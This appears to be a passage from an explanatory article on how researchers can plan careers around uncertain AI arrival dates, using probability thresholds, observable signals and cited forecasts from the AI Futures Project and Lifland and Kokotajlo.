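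A researcher can ignore most of these changes by working out in advance which probability would alter the decision. If the safety researcher keeps her 25% for 2045, planning for 2028 remains the better choice until the probability of 2028 falls below about 20%. If the biologist still considers 2035 twice as likely as 2045, he should switch to his quicker project only when the chance of arrival in 2028 rises above about 84%. He should therefore carry on with his current project even if he accepts 65%, the AI Futures Project's highest figure for the chance that AI beats top experts before 2028.

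Some observations are worth acting on:

- **AI can do your kind of project.** Every few months, give the best available model a piece of your own unpublished work that took you several weeks, and time how long it takes to get a result you would accept, including checking. If that falls to a day, postpone or drop similar projects, whatever the forecasts say about AGI.
- **AI's contribution to AI research stalls or jumps.** Lifland and colleagues track the pace of progress, the uplift in researchers' productivity and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If all three stay flat for a year while companies keep adding chips, later dates become more likely. If independent assessors find another doubling in the pace, earlier ones do.
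- **A predicted date passes.** If 2028 ends without the expected AI, the two researchers' probabilities become 67% for 2035 and 33% for 2045, and the safety researcher should now plan mainly for 2035.
- **Governments or companies agree to slow down.** A binding limit makes later dates more likely, but progress could resume quickly if it ended.
- **Employers or funders change what they pay for.** A shortage of junior posts can end a career plan years before AI can do the whole job.

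It helps to write down what you expect to see by a certain date and then check. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for their own scenario, in which the final stage, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, takes place in 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace of progress, this stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any speed-up from AI.

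The best time to review a plan is just before a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as a five-year grant or a move abroad. A doctorate is much easier to leave than to get into, so an applicant who is unsure about the date can accept a place, start with a project that produces something useful in the first year, and then decide whether to continue.
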